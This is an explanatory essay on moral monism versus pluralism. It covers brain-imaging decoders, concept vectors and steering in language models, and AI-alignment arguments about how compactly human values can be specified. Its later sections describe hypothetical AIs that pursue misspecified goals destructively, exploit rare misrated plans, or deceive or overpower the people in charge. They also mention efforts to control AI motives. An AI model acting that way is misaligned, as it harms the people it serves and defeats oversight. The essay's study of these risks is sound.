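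Different patterns of brain activity do not always mean different computations. In *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*, participants made moral and perceptual choices about the same stimuli. The same mathematical model of decision-making fitted both kinds of choice well, but the patterns of brain activity differed, and some areas responded in opposite directions to moral and perceptual conflict.

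Researchers can learn more by training a decoder to predict people's judgments of how wrong harmful acts are, then testing it on impure acts. In the invented example, the decoder would learn that both voxels become more active as harm gets worse, and it would rank the impure acts correctly. If the brain represented the wrongness of impurity in an unrelated way, the decoder would fail.

### Shared regions and distinguishable patterns

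Khoudary, Hanna and colleagues (2022), in *A functional neuroimaging investigation of Moral Foundations Theory*, scanned 27 people as they judged 120 one-sentence stories, 15 in each of eight categories: physical harm, emotional harm, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority, purity and ordinary social norms. Participants had six seconds to read each story and rate its wrongness from 1 to 4.

The researchers used a method that breaks the relationship between the task and brain activity into dimensions, rather than training a classifier. They decided beforehand how to interpret the possible results. Finding one dimension for each foundation would strongly support modules in the brain. Finding dimensions that separated some foundations in ways the theory did not predict would be only weak evidence for such modules, though strong evidence for pluralism.

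They got the second result. Two dimensions were statistically significant, and together they accounted for 47.5 percent of the relationship between task and brain activity. The first mainly separated social norms from moral violations, with purity furthest from the norms. The second separated physical harm from loyalty, fairness and social norms.

The method always produces uncorrelated dimensions, so their independence is not a finding about the brain. The evidence for pluralism has to come from which categories the dimensions separate, and with 27 participants, those categories could easily change in a new sample.

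Khoudary and colleagues also tested the older division between individualizing and binding foundations and found no significant difference (p = 0.138). The difference became significant when they left authority out of the binding group (p = 0.019), but they got the idea of leaving it out from their first analysis of the same data. The second test is therefore much less convincing than one planned in advance.

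*Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology* (Hopp, Amir and colleagues, 2023) used a similar task with 64 people. Across the foundations, moral violations produced more activity than breaches of convention (such as drinking coffee with a spoon) in brain regions that people use to work out what others are thinking.

They then trained a classifier to distinguish the eight categories. According to a figure reproduced by Tasoff (2023) in *Moral reasoning found to display characteristic patterns in the brain*, they tested it on one participant at a time after training it on the others, so it had to find patterns that different people share. It reliably identified the category, while guessing would be right only one time in eight. The first author, Frederic Hopp, told UC Santa Barbara that monism and pluralism are "not necessarily mutually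 exclusive".

He is right that the results are compatible with both views. Schein and Gray expect people to use general abilities, such as perceiving intentions, for every moral judgment, and the shared regions fit that expectation well. But Haidt's theory also requires people to work out who did what on purpose before they can recognise a betrayal or a theft. The distinguishable patterns fit Haidt's theory, but Gray could answer that people know whether they are reading about incest or theft, and that this knowledge must be somewhere in the brain whatever mechanism produces the verdict.

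Some earlier studies compared only harm and purity. According to Khoudary and colleagues, Wasserman, Chakroff and colleagues (2017) found that the two domains engage different parts of the same network for thinking about other minds. Chakroff and colleagues (2016) reported that brain activity carried information about intent for harmful acts but not for impure ones, which agrees with the behavioural finding that intent matters less when people judge impure acts.

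However, both studies used the same scans. The impure stories included smearing faeces on one's own face and having sex with a sibling, while the harmful ones included giving someone food poisoning. The two kinds of story also differ in how weird they are and whom they affect, a problem that weakened the early behavioural experiments too. The scans therefore cannot show whether the brain treats intent differently because an act is impure.

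### Four dimensions in a film

People rarely rate one-sentence stories in daily life, so Chen, Santavirta and colleagues used a feature film in *Four-dimensional neural space for moral inference* (2026). They scanned 96 people as they watched *Tears of April*, a drama about the Finnish Civil War, without asking them to judge anything. Another 43 people watched the film in short clips and rated how strongly 20 qualities, such as care, betrayal, authority and pleasure, were present.

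Many of these ratings rose and fell together, and the researchers sorted them into four clusters:

| Cluster | Qualities |
|---|---|
| Virtue | Care, fairness, loyalty, liberty, sanctity, moral righteousness, pleasure, calmness |
| Vice | Harm, cheating, betrayal, oppression, degradation, moral injustice, displeasure, arousal |
| Hierarchy | Authority, actions that affect a group |
| Rebellion | Subversion, actions that affect one person |

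They then looked for brain activity that changed with each cluster during the film. Vice involved the widest range of regions, while hierarchy was mostly associated with reduced activity. All four clusters were associated with activity in the temporoparietal junction, a region involved in understanding other people's thoughts, and in the nearby inferior parietal lobe.

Chen and colleagues conclude that moral inference has a "low-dimensional" neural basis, but they derived the number four from the ratings, before using the brain data. It reflects which qualities tend to appear together in one film. Soldiers in a war drama give orders and act in groups, so authority and collective action will share scenes. A film about a strict grandmother might instead pair authority with actions that affect one person.

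The choice of qualities also made virtue and vice likely to appear, because the raters scored pleasure, displeasure, moral righteousness and moral injustice as well as the moral foundations. A pleasant scene in which people behave well would score highly on many of these items at once. The result suggests that care and loyalty can be hard to separate in ordinary events, but it is weak evidence about whether they have separate mechanisms, since the mind can distinguish qualities that often occur together.

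It is also uncertain how much of the brain activity was moral. Regions that responded to more of the film's social features, as measured in an earlier study, also tended to respond to more of its moral features. Viewers gave no moral ratings in the scanner, so the researchers can't tell how much each person was condemning a character rather than just following the plot.

### A single signature of wrongness

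In the preprint *A sensitive and specific neural signature robustly predicts graded computations*, Hopp, Youk and colleagues tried to predict how wrong a participant would judge an act, whatever its domain. They trained a decoder on 64 people and tested it on three further samples. The signature it learned is a set of weights across the brain that turns a pattern of activity into a predicted rating from 1 to 4.

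| Sample | Participants | Correlation with ratings, everyone pooled | Average correlation within each person | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, California | 64 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Validation, California | 30 | 0.60 | 0.80 or 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Replication, Duke University | 27 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 1.10 |
| Generalisation, Amsterdam | 30 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 1.03 |

(The supplement gives two different values for the validation sample.)

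The within-person correlations are impressive because they show that the signature usually ranks a person's judgments correctly, even in another country and another scanner. It is much worse at predicting the ratings themselves. If all four ratings were equally common, someone who always guessed 2.5 would have a typical error of √1.25, or about 1.12. The signature did only slightly better than that in Amsterdam and at Duke.

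The signature also distinguished some ratings better than others. In the new samples, it told acts rated 2 from acts rated 3 at least 96 percent of the time, but it told acts rated 1 from acts rated 2 only 59 to 80 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. One possible reason is that the lowest ratings go mostly to breaches of social norms, and the signature may partly detect whether a story is about morality.

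The predictions for individual stories suggest the same thing. Across all the stories in the validation sample, the signature's average response correlated with average wrongness at 0.55, or 0.45 without the social norm stories. Within single domains, the results varied widely between samples. Purity was the only domain in which the signature predicted the more serious violations in all four samples, with correlations from 0.51 to 0.95. For physical harm, the correlation was 0.62 in the discovery sample but −0.27, 0.25 and 0.21 in the others. Each domain had few stories, so these figures are rough, but the signature does not look like a general harm detector.

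The signature does seem to measure something more specific than feeling bad. It hardly predicted how negative people felt about unpleasant pictures (0.04) or how disgusted they were by disgusting ones (0.03). An existing signature of disgust also predicted moral ratings poorly, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.15 when the researchers pooled everyone's data. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that feelings of disgust produce moral judgment in general, though Haidt ties disgust mainly to purity. An existing signature of negative feelings did somewhat better, at 0.16 to 0.46.

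The pooled correlations in the new samples hardly changed (0.54, 0.51 and 0.39) when the researchers retrained the decoder without data from the occipital lobe, which handles much of vision. This suggests that the decoder did not rely mainly on differences in what participants saw.

These studies are less independent than they appear. The discovery sample is the same size as the 2023 study's and also comes from Santa Barbara, and the Duke sample matches Khoudary's in size, sex ratio and average age, so each pair probably includes the same people. *The Moral Foundations MRI Collection* (Hopp, Youk and colleagues, 2026) makes four of these datasets public, with 152 participants in total. Other groups can now check the results, but they will need new vignettes as well as new participants to find out how much the patterns depend on this set.

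### From harm to purity and back

The same preprint reports the more informative test, which trains a decoder in one domain and uses it in another. The table gives the average within-person correlation between predicted and actual wrongness, with a column for each decoder and a row for each kind of act. The common decoder was trained on all domains.

| Acts judged | Common | Physical harm | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
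|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0.22 |
| Emotional harm | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.43 |
| Fairness | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.17 | −0.04 | 0.26 |
| Liberty | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.47 | −0.32 | −0.28 | 0.29 |
| Loyalty | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Authority | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.25 |
| Purity | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
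| Social norms | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

The decoder trained on physical harm scored 0.57 when predicting the wrongness of impure acts. It scored only 0.36 on physical harm itself, and the decoder trained on purity scored 0.43 on impure acts. If the brain represented the wrongness of harm and impurity in unrelated ways, the harm decoder should not have done this well on impure acts.

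Gray could reasonably count this as support, since he thinks people see impure acts as harmful. But the purity decoder also predicted the wrongness of emotional harm, with a correlation of 0.43, and that doesn't show that people condemn insults because they find them impure. The two domains share some of their neural code, but the correlations don't show that the shared part is a perception of harm. It could be a reaction to what happens to bodies, since physical injuries and impure acts often both involve the body.

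The decoders for loyalty and authority transferred poorly to other domains, but they also failed in their own, at 0.18 and −0.03. They probably had too little to learn from, so their poor transfer is very weak evidence for the pluralist view that these domains rely on separate mechanisms.

The common decoder did well in every moral domain, with correlations from 0.77 to 0.90, but poorly for social norms. Hopp, Youk and colleagues conclude that people compute wrongness through "a shared and distributed neural code". This supports monism, but less than it seems to, because every participant had to turn every judgment into a number from 1 to 4, and even a mind with six separate moral modules would need a common scale to do that. Similarly, a diner can rate soup and cake on the same scale of tastiness, although different receptors respond to salt and sugar. The common code may therefore belong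 to a late stage of judgment that follows separate earlier processes.

Brain scans are also too slow to show whether people perceive a victim before or after they reach a verdict. In Khoudary's study, the categories differed most in the scan that began 12 seconds after a story appeared, whereas participants in Schein and Gray's timed task classified acts in less than one second. Even a perfect decoder of perceived harm would not show which came first. To find out, researchers would have to change the brain activity and see whether the verdict changes.

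### Directions inside a language model

Researchers can make such changes in a language model, which turns the words it processes into long lists of numbers called activations. If they run the model on their own computers, they can record every activation and alter any of them.

One common method is to look for a concept vector. Researchers give a language model many sentences about cruelty and many similar sentences without it, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in the model's activation space associated with cruelty. They can do the same for betrayal or degradation.

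The next step is to measure how much these directions overlap. Suppose there are only two activations, and the vector for harm is (3, 1) while the vector for impurity is (1, 3). Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, is:

(3 × 1 + 1 × 3) / (√10 × √10) = 0.6

Both vectors point partly along the diagonal (1, 1), so one researcher could describe the diagonal as a single moral direction, while another could note that the two vectors are easy to tell apart. Both descriptions would be accurate, as with six correlated factors and one general factor.

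In an early result of this kind, Patrick Schramowski and colleagues reported in 2022 that BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, contained a "moral direction". They turned phrases about actions into vectors and found the line along which these vectors varied most. An action's position on that line corresponded fairly well to people's opinions on whether one should do it.

This does not show that morality is a single thing, even in BERT. A method designed to find the main line of variation will find one whether or not there are others. Good and bad actions also differ in how pleasant they are, so part of the direction may reflect ordinary approval. Developers have since built much larger models and trained them to give answers that people approve of, which could change how the models represent moral concepts.

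After finding a direction for a concept, researchers can steer the model by adding that vector to its activations, or removing it, while the model produces an answer. If adding the impurity vector makes the model harsher about incest but not about assault, the vector has a fairly specific effect. If it makes the model harsher about everything, including minor offences, it is closer to a general direction for disapproval. Researchers also need to add random vectors of the same length as a control, because any large disturbance can change a model's answers.

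Steering could test a model in a way that is hardly possible with people. Researchers could build a vector for suffering from sentences about illness and accidents, which involve no wrongdoer, and remove it while the model judges the siblings Julie and Mark. If the model stopped condemning them, its verdict would depend on something like perceived harm. If it stopped only when the researchers removed a vector for degradation, its verdict would depend on something else. Neither result would show how people judge the siblings.

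### Giving models human questionnaires

Giving a model the Moral Foundations Questionnaire is simpler than using these methods, and the answers are easy to score. But the questionnaire may not measure the same thing in a model as it does in people.

The questionnaires already have trouble with measurement invariance between human groups, and a language model differs from a person far more than a Swede differs from a Korean. A person who agrees that chastity is an important virtue may have lived by that belief, while a model may have learned the statement, and how American conservatives tend to answer it, from psychology articles. If the model's answer changes when someone reverses the order of the options, the score mostly reflects the format of the question.

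Factor analysis of a language model's answers may also find factors that do not resemble those in human answers. Asking one model the same questions a thousand times is not equivalent to asking a thousand people with different upbringings, so any factors would describe variation in that model's output.

A model that scores poorly on a moral questionnaire may still have moral concepts. Researchers could check whether its loyalty score predicts anything else, such as the advice it gives to someone who wants to report a dishonest friend. If it does not, there is little reason to call the score a measure of loyalty.

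Internal measurements avoid only some of these difficulties. If researchers build concept vectors from sentences sorted into Haidt's foundations, they will get one vector for each foundation, because the method produces a vector for every category it is given. Sorting sentences into Curry's seven types of cooperation would produce seven vectors for the same reason. A set of categories gains support only if it works better than reasonable alternatives on new material, for instance by predicting which judgments change together when researchers steer the model.

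### What a model can reveal about human minds

Language models learn from what people write, so their internal structure is best treated as evidence about how people talk about morality. That evidence is useful, but Gray and Haidt mainly disagree about the mechanism of moral judgment. Gray accepts that purity is important in moral rhetoric, so both sides should expect a language model to have a separate direction for purity. People use different words for defilement and sin than for theft, and a model must represent that difference to predict words well.

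A single moral direction in a language model would be similarly ambiguous. People call murder, fraud and blasphemy "wrong", so a model could learn that these words appear in similar sentences even if people judge the three through unrelated processes.

Language models are more useful for testing claims about what a learner needs to start with. Haidt and his colleagues think that children learn about care or purity easily because evolution prepared them to. If a language model without that preparation learned from text alone to separate the foundations, the separation in adults would be weaker evidence that the foundations are innate, since culture might be enough to teach it. The comparison with children has limits, because a large model is trained on far more words than a child could ever hear. A child also sees faces, feels pain and gets scolded, and does most of this learning before they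 can read.

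## How compactly human values could be specified under each theory

Whether morality is one thing or many matters to people who build AI systems, because if every wrong came down to harm, they might be able to tell a machine what to avoid in a few lines. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, has long argued that no such short instruction exists.

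In Yudkowsky's parable *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone whose mother is in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre. A genie could grant the wish by throwing her out. The person also wanted her alive and unhurt, along with many other things nobody would think to mention. Yudkowsky accepts that a finite message could describe all the judgments a person would make, but adds that "just because this complexity is finite does not make it small".

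Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* (2016), an entry in the online reference Arbital, claims that what people value consists of many independent facts, that no simple principle generates them, and that a small mistake in stating them can destroy most of the value. He imagines someone explaining worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person living in a simulation. Each correction adds something that the AI could not have inferred from the earlier ones.

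His general reason for expecting no short formula is a counting argument. Most strings of 1,000 bytes have no shorter description, and he notes that fewer than 1 in 1,024 can be compressed to 990 bytes. The real share is far smaller, fewer than 1 in 2⁷⁹, because 10 bytes are 80 bits. But this applies to strings picked at random. Photographs and novels compress well because the processes that produce them leave patterns, and evolution and culture may have left patterns in human values too. Haidt, Gray, Curry and Fiske each propose such a pattern.

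### How much one omission could cost

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a mind with nearly all human values but no dislike of repetition. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends, but doesn't care whether it really does either. He concludes that losing any one of several values could leave a future with almost nothing of worth. In the Arbital entry's numerical example, an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte specification might achieve none of the value, rather than 95 percent of it.

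How much harm it does to leave out part of human values depends on how the parts combine and on how hard the AI pursues the parts it knows about. Suppose a good life depends on companionship and freedom, and a planner has 100 units of effort to divide between them. If the total value is the sum of the two, a planner that knows only about companionship can put all its effort there and lose nothing. If the total value is the square root of their product, an even split gives √(50 × 50) = 50, while putting everything into companionship gives √(100 × 0) = 0. But a weak planner that can move only ten units away from an even split still achieves √(60 × 40), or about 49. In this example, an omission is disastrous only when neither good can replace the other and the planner is powerful.

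Katja Grace, in *But exactly how complex and fragile*, doubts that imperfect values are so dangerous. The world is already full of people, corporations and political processes that do not share broad human values, and law and social pressure restrain them. She does not find it obvious that imperfectly aligned AI would be worse. Her comparison works well for weak planners, which others can stop before they redirect too much effort. It is less reassuring about an AI that could overcome the law, the case Yudkowsky worries about.

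A programmer could still leave something out under a theory with only one moral domain. One who follows Haidt or Curry might forget a domain, such as loyalty or property, while one who follows Gray might forget a kind of victim. Even with the right principle, an AI that tried to prevent all harm but did not recognise that pigs can suffer would treat pigs terribly.

### Description length and the choice of language

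Description length measures compactness as the size of the shortest specification that reproduces a set of judgments in an agreed language. The usual unit is the bit, a choice between two options, so 4 bits can distinguish 2⁴ = 16 possibilities. There is no general method for finding the shortest specification, so a working one gives only an upper bound on the description length.

How compactly a value can be specified depends on the language used. "Do not steal" has 12 characters, including spaces, which take 96 bits at 8 bits each. That is enough for a reader who knows English. A machine that can only track the positions of objects would also need definitions of ownership and consent, and a way to distinguish borrowing from theft.

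Mathematicians have shown that this dependence has a limit. If A and B are two general-purpose programming languages, then for any set of judgments:

length in A ≤ length in B + length of a program in A that interprets B

The interpreter has the same length whatever B describes. A million-bit interpreter adds little to the length of a billion-bit specification, but it makes up nearly all of the total length when the specification is a 96-bit commandment. A claim that human values are simple therefore means little until someone specifies what the machine can already interpret.

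Description length also ignores how much computation a specification takes to run. Yudkowsky mentions the possibility of a very small program that replays whole evolutionary histories until one produces a species like ours. It might identify human values in very few bits, but it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species on the way.

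### Detectors, a combining rule and settings

A specification of moral judgment can be divided into three parts. Detectors pick out the morally relevant features of a situation, such as harm, kin, an owner or an insult. A combining rule turns their outputs into a verdict. Settings adjust the detectors and the rule to a particular person or culture.

Suppose a woman sells her late grandmother's ring, which her brother believed was his. One detector has to work out who owned the ring, and another whether she has neglected a duty to her family. Say they score the violations at 0.8 for property and 0.5 for family, on a scale from 0 to 1. If property has a weight of 10 and family a weight of 12, a simple additive rule gives:

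10 × 0.8 + 12 × 0.5 = 14

Now suppose that, by local custom, a grandmother's jewellery goes to her granddaughters. In that case the woman owned the ring, so the property score falls to zero. This one fact about inheritance reduces the total wrongness by more than half, to 6, without any change in the weights.

The four theories divide the work differently:

| Theory | What the detectors must recognise | Combining rule | Settings |
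|---|---|---|---|
| Moral foundations | Suffering, unequal treatment, undeserved rewards, betrayal, disrespect, degradation | Weigh six concerns | The strength of each concern, and what counts as an insult or a defilement |
| Dyadic morality | Broken norms, unpleasant feelings, intentions, vulnerable patients, damage, causes | Compare the act with one template | Beliefs about who or what is vulnerable |
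| Morality as cooperation | Kin, group members, favours owed, contests, rank, disputed goods, prior possession | Weigh seven rules | The strength of each rule, and who counts as kin or owner |
| Relational models | The relationship between the people, with its ranks, balances and ratios | Find the model that applies and check whether the act violates it | Which model governs which relationship, and local precedents |

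The dyadic theory has the simplest rule, but its detectors have to handle the most varied cases. To reproduce the Brahmans' verdict on a son who eats chicken after his father's funeral, a harm detector has to encode that the meal endangers the father's soul, and a purity detector has to encode that it is forbidden. Both theories need this information, though they place it in different parts of the specification.

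### Counting the bits

Start with Curry's seven domains and give each a weight of 4 bits, so that it can take any of 16 values. The weights take 7 × 4 = 28 bits. If some wrongs are better or worse in combination than their separate weights imply, the rule also needs a term for each pair of domains. Seven domains form 21 pairs, which add 21 × 4 = 84 bits. The same calculation for the other theories gives:

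| Theory | Weights | Bits for weights | Bits for pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality as cooperation | 7 | 28 | 84 | 112 |
| Moral foundations | 6 | 24 | 60 | 84 |
| Relational models | 4 | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Dyadic morality, harm as one score | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Dyadic morality, with intention, causation and suffering separate | 3 | 12 | 12 | 24 |

A single harm score saves 108 of Curry's 112 bits. That saving is less than 14 characters of text at eight bits each ("Do not steal" has 12), and the harm score still requires some way of identifying agents, patients and damage.

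Simple settings also take few bits. Separate weights for each of the 60 societies in Curry's first survey would take 60 × 28 = 1,680 bits, or 210 bytes. In relational models theory, the settings can easily take more bits than the rule. Naming the main model for each of 20 common relationships takes 2 bits each, or 40 in total. If every relationship can mix all four models in different strengths, at 4 bits per strength, the settings take 20 × 4 × 4 = 320 bits.

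The detectors are much larger than the rule that combines them. Yudkowsky compares specifying worthwhile happiness by hand to writing a formal rule for recognising pictures of cats, which he considers impossible. Programs that recognise cats learn from examples and store what they learn in a great many adjustable numbers. Suppose a detector for betrayal or theft needed only a million such numbers, at 4 bits each. Seven detectors would then take 28 million bits, and Curry's combining rule would be 0.0004 percent of the total.

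This suggests that the number of moral dimensions matters much less than the detectors. The argument is right about the weights, but it depends on more dimensions not requiring more or larger detectors. Suppose all moral detectors share a component of 20 million bits for understanding people, intentions and causes, and each of the seven domains needs another million of its own, for a total of 27 million. If Gray can replace the seven special parts with one general account of damage that also takes a million bits, the total falls to 21 million. Almost all of the 6 million bits saved come from the detectors rather than the combining rule.

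Gray's theory may allow a shorter specification of human values, depending on what the harms people perceive have in common. If a general understanding of injury and loss is enough to see why someone thinks a flag-burner has damaged the nation, a single account of damage may suffice. But if a programmer has to add separate instructions for nations, souls, ancestors and insulted elders, the harm detector could grow as large as the seven detectors it replaces. The specification would then be hardly any shorter, even if people did use a single mechanism for moral judgment.

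The argument also depends on the combining rule being simple. If each of the seven detectors outputs one of 16 levels, there are 16⁷, or about 268 million, possible combinations. If the rule followed no pattern, specifying it would require a separate verdict for each combination, which takes just over a billion bits at 4 bits per verdict. With a single dimension, the list has 16 entries and takes 64 bits. The number of dimensions therefore matters a great deal if people's judgments follow no pattern, but very little if those judgments are close to a weighted sum of the detectors' outputs. None of the four theories is specified precisely enough to tell which is true. Psychologists could find out by asking people to judge acts that violate several domains at once and checking how well the separate weights predict the answers.

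### Growing many values from a few

A specification could also be shorter if it described how people come to have their values instead of listing them. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) divides human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several millennia of social and cultural evolution. For the mammalian part, it uses seven emotional systems that the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven described: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. An AI would start with a rough version of these and refine it by observing people.

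Sarma and Hay think this starting point may be much simpler than human society suggests, because apparent conflicts of values are sometimes only conflicts of position. In their example, one friend wants Indian food and the other Italian, but the first really wants something spicy and the second wants noodles. A Thai restaurant would suit both.

The seven names are short, but each stands for brain circuits that respond to particular things. For instance, Sarma and Hay associate care with the oxytocin system and part of the hypothalamus. An AI has neither, so its designers would have to specify a detector for what makes a mammal feel tender. The list also has no obvious counterpart to fairness. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), which restates the proposal, acknowledges major controversies in the fields it draws on. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) still presents the proposal as a possible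 way to build AI with compatible values without copying human biases.

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, proposes that a value is a concept that has acquired a good or bad feeling through its association with rewards. Such feelings spread, as when someone who was attacked in a street starts to dread walking there. Physical pleasure and pain are one source of reward, and Sotala suggests that Haidt's moral foundations could be another. A short list of foundations would then be compatible with a very long list of values, because the foundations would be inputs to the learning process that produces those values.

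Sotala also shows why a specification needs the reasons behind a preference. American law traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land. Once aeroplanes were invented, this rule would have made every transcontinental flight a series of trespasses. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. A property detector that recorded only the old rule would have ruled out these flights. One that also represented why people care about owning land could have predicted that most landowners would lose little from them. Sotala admits that his framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions.

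De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, goes further and denies that human values are irreducibly complex. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as health. In his model, the value of an outcome is whatever it is worth for its own sake, plus the difference that the person expects it to make to other valued outcomes:

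V(outcome) = intrinsic value + sum of its expected effects on other values

His main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine only to avoid the flu. Suppose she gives flu a value of −50 and staying well a value of 0, and believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 30 to 10 percent. Her expected loss falls from 15 to 5, so the vaccine is worth 10 to her. A specification that includes her beliefs and her dislike of flu doesn't need a separate entry for vaccines.

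This could make a specification much shorter. It also suits Gray's theory well, since people's beliefs about hell or the nation would then help predict what they condemn. But de Font-Reaulx does not say how many things people value for their own sake. Yudkowsky's entry reproduces a long list by the philosopher William Frankena, which includes knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation.

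Yudkowsky also warns against treating one of these values as merely a means to another, such as assuming that people want freedom only for the sake of happiness because a little more freedom often makes them happier. A sufficiently powerful AI that cared only about happiness would produce brains fixed at maximum happiness and leave freedom out. De Font-Reaulx's method can predict that Miriam would hate an unprecedented catastrophe. To predict that she would also reject a pleasant future without freedom, it must have identified freedom as something she values for itself.

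### When a system already has the detectors

A language model that has learned about people from their writing may not need anyone to supply the detectors. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, observed that OpenAI's GPT-4 usually gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and did what users meant. He argued that such a model would soon be able to judge whether an outcome was good or bad about as well as an ordinary person, and that people could use its answers as an adequate statement of human values.

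In terms of description length, Barnett's argument is about what remains to be specified once a machine has a detailed model of people. Suppose the model contains about a million concepts, including "betrayal" and "theft". Pointing to one concept takes 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. Pointing to seven takes 140 bits, and adding Curry's weights and pairs brings the total to 252. Under monism, pointing to perceived harm and giving it a weight takes 24 bits. That is about ten times shorter, but the difference is only 228 bits, which is about what a computer needs to store 28 letters.

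Barnett quotes another Arbital entry that allowed for something like this. It says a formula for learning human values from evidence could plausibly be much simpler than a direct statement of those values, but adds that, as of 2017, critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal for one. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that there are suitable concepts to point to. In 14 models, the study found internal directions for five moral foundations that agreed with human judgments, and steering along those directions could shift the models' moral answers.

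A concept can be accurate enough for conversation but not for a powerful planner. Suppose a model wrongly rates one terrible outcome in a million as excellent. Someone who asks it about ten ordinary plans has about a 0.001 percent chance of meeting such an error. A planner that searches a billion plans for the highest rating will find about a thousand wrongly rated plans and may well choose one. Yudkowsky raises the related problem that examples used to teach values may never include the cases where two possible meanings lead to different judgments.

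The main reply to Barnett is that understanding values differs from pursuing them. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, wrote that an AI could of course work out what people value by reading about them, and that the hard part is making it care. Yudkowsky later added a note to his parable explaining that the story is about the complexity of what an AI would have to want, not about whether a superintelligence could understand human values.

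Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers had once presented two difficulties, stating the right goal and getting an AI to pursue it, and that language models had made the first look easier. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. He cited a talk in which Soares used the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods a room because its instruction to fill a cauldron leaves out everything else Mickey cares about. Rob Bensinger, another MIRI researcher, has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language so well so early.

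Barnett is persuasive on this point, but his argument leaves the second difficulty largely unresolved. Description length measures how much information a machine needs, not how the machine uses it. A swindler needs a good detector of trust and vulnerability just as much as a friend does. The remainder may be short, but a mistake in it could do great harm. In the bit count above, a single extra bit could reverse the sign of every verdict, so that a system with perfect detectors would seek out the worst acts instead of avoiding them.

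A year later, Barnett restated his argument with more emphasis on behaviour, writing that language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended, not with the rigid literalism imagined in the old thought experiments. This bears on the second difficulty, because following an instruction involves more than understanding it. But the evidence is limited to the requests people made of the models of that time, and good behaviour on ordinary requests can have many causes besides a concern for human values.

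The disagreement continued after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* critiques one of the book's central arguments, that AIs trained with current methods will have motives too alien to be safe. The essay belongs to a series whose author hopes to control the motives and options of AIs well enough to use their labour in making the next generation safe. If that works, the first such systems would need something narrower than a complete specification of human values, such as a reliable refusal to deceive or overpower the people in charge, though this would still require detectors for deception and overpowering.

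### Values outside morality and judgments after reflection

Even a perfect specification of moral judgment would cover only part of what people value. De Font-Reaulx lists fast cars, burgers, the preservation of the tiger and a goal for Liverpool among the things people care about, and it isn't morally wrong to be indifferent to Liverpool. The mind that replays one experience forever need not hurt, cheat, betray or degrade anyone, so an AI that had learned every judgment in Haidt's and Curry's questionnaires might not judge that future to be wrong. The length of a moral specification is therefore at most a lower limit on how long a specification of human values would be, and Frankena's list suggests that the rest could be long.

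Describing what people condemn today also differs from stating what they would endorse on reflection. A specification that reproduced everyone's present judgments would include those of the relatives who celebrated the killing of Zahra al-Azzo. Some judgments also depend on factual mistakes. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help someone smoke if they want to only because they falsely believe smoking is nearly harmless. His method can predict both what the smoker wants now and what they would want with accurate beliefs, but it cannot determine which of the two the AI should serve.

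A short instruction to follow people's considered judgments may not be enough to specify their values because, as Sotala points out, reflection may not lead to a single answer. When someone settles a dilemma about abortion by attending first to the foetus and then to the woman, the losing intuition may weaken, and that can change how the person settles the next dilemma. Ten dilemmas can come in 3,628,800 orders. Naming one order takes only 22 bits, but the right order can't be determined from a description of the person's present judgments.
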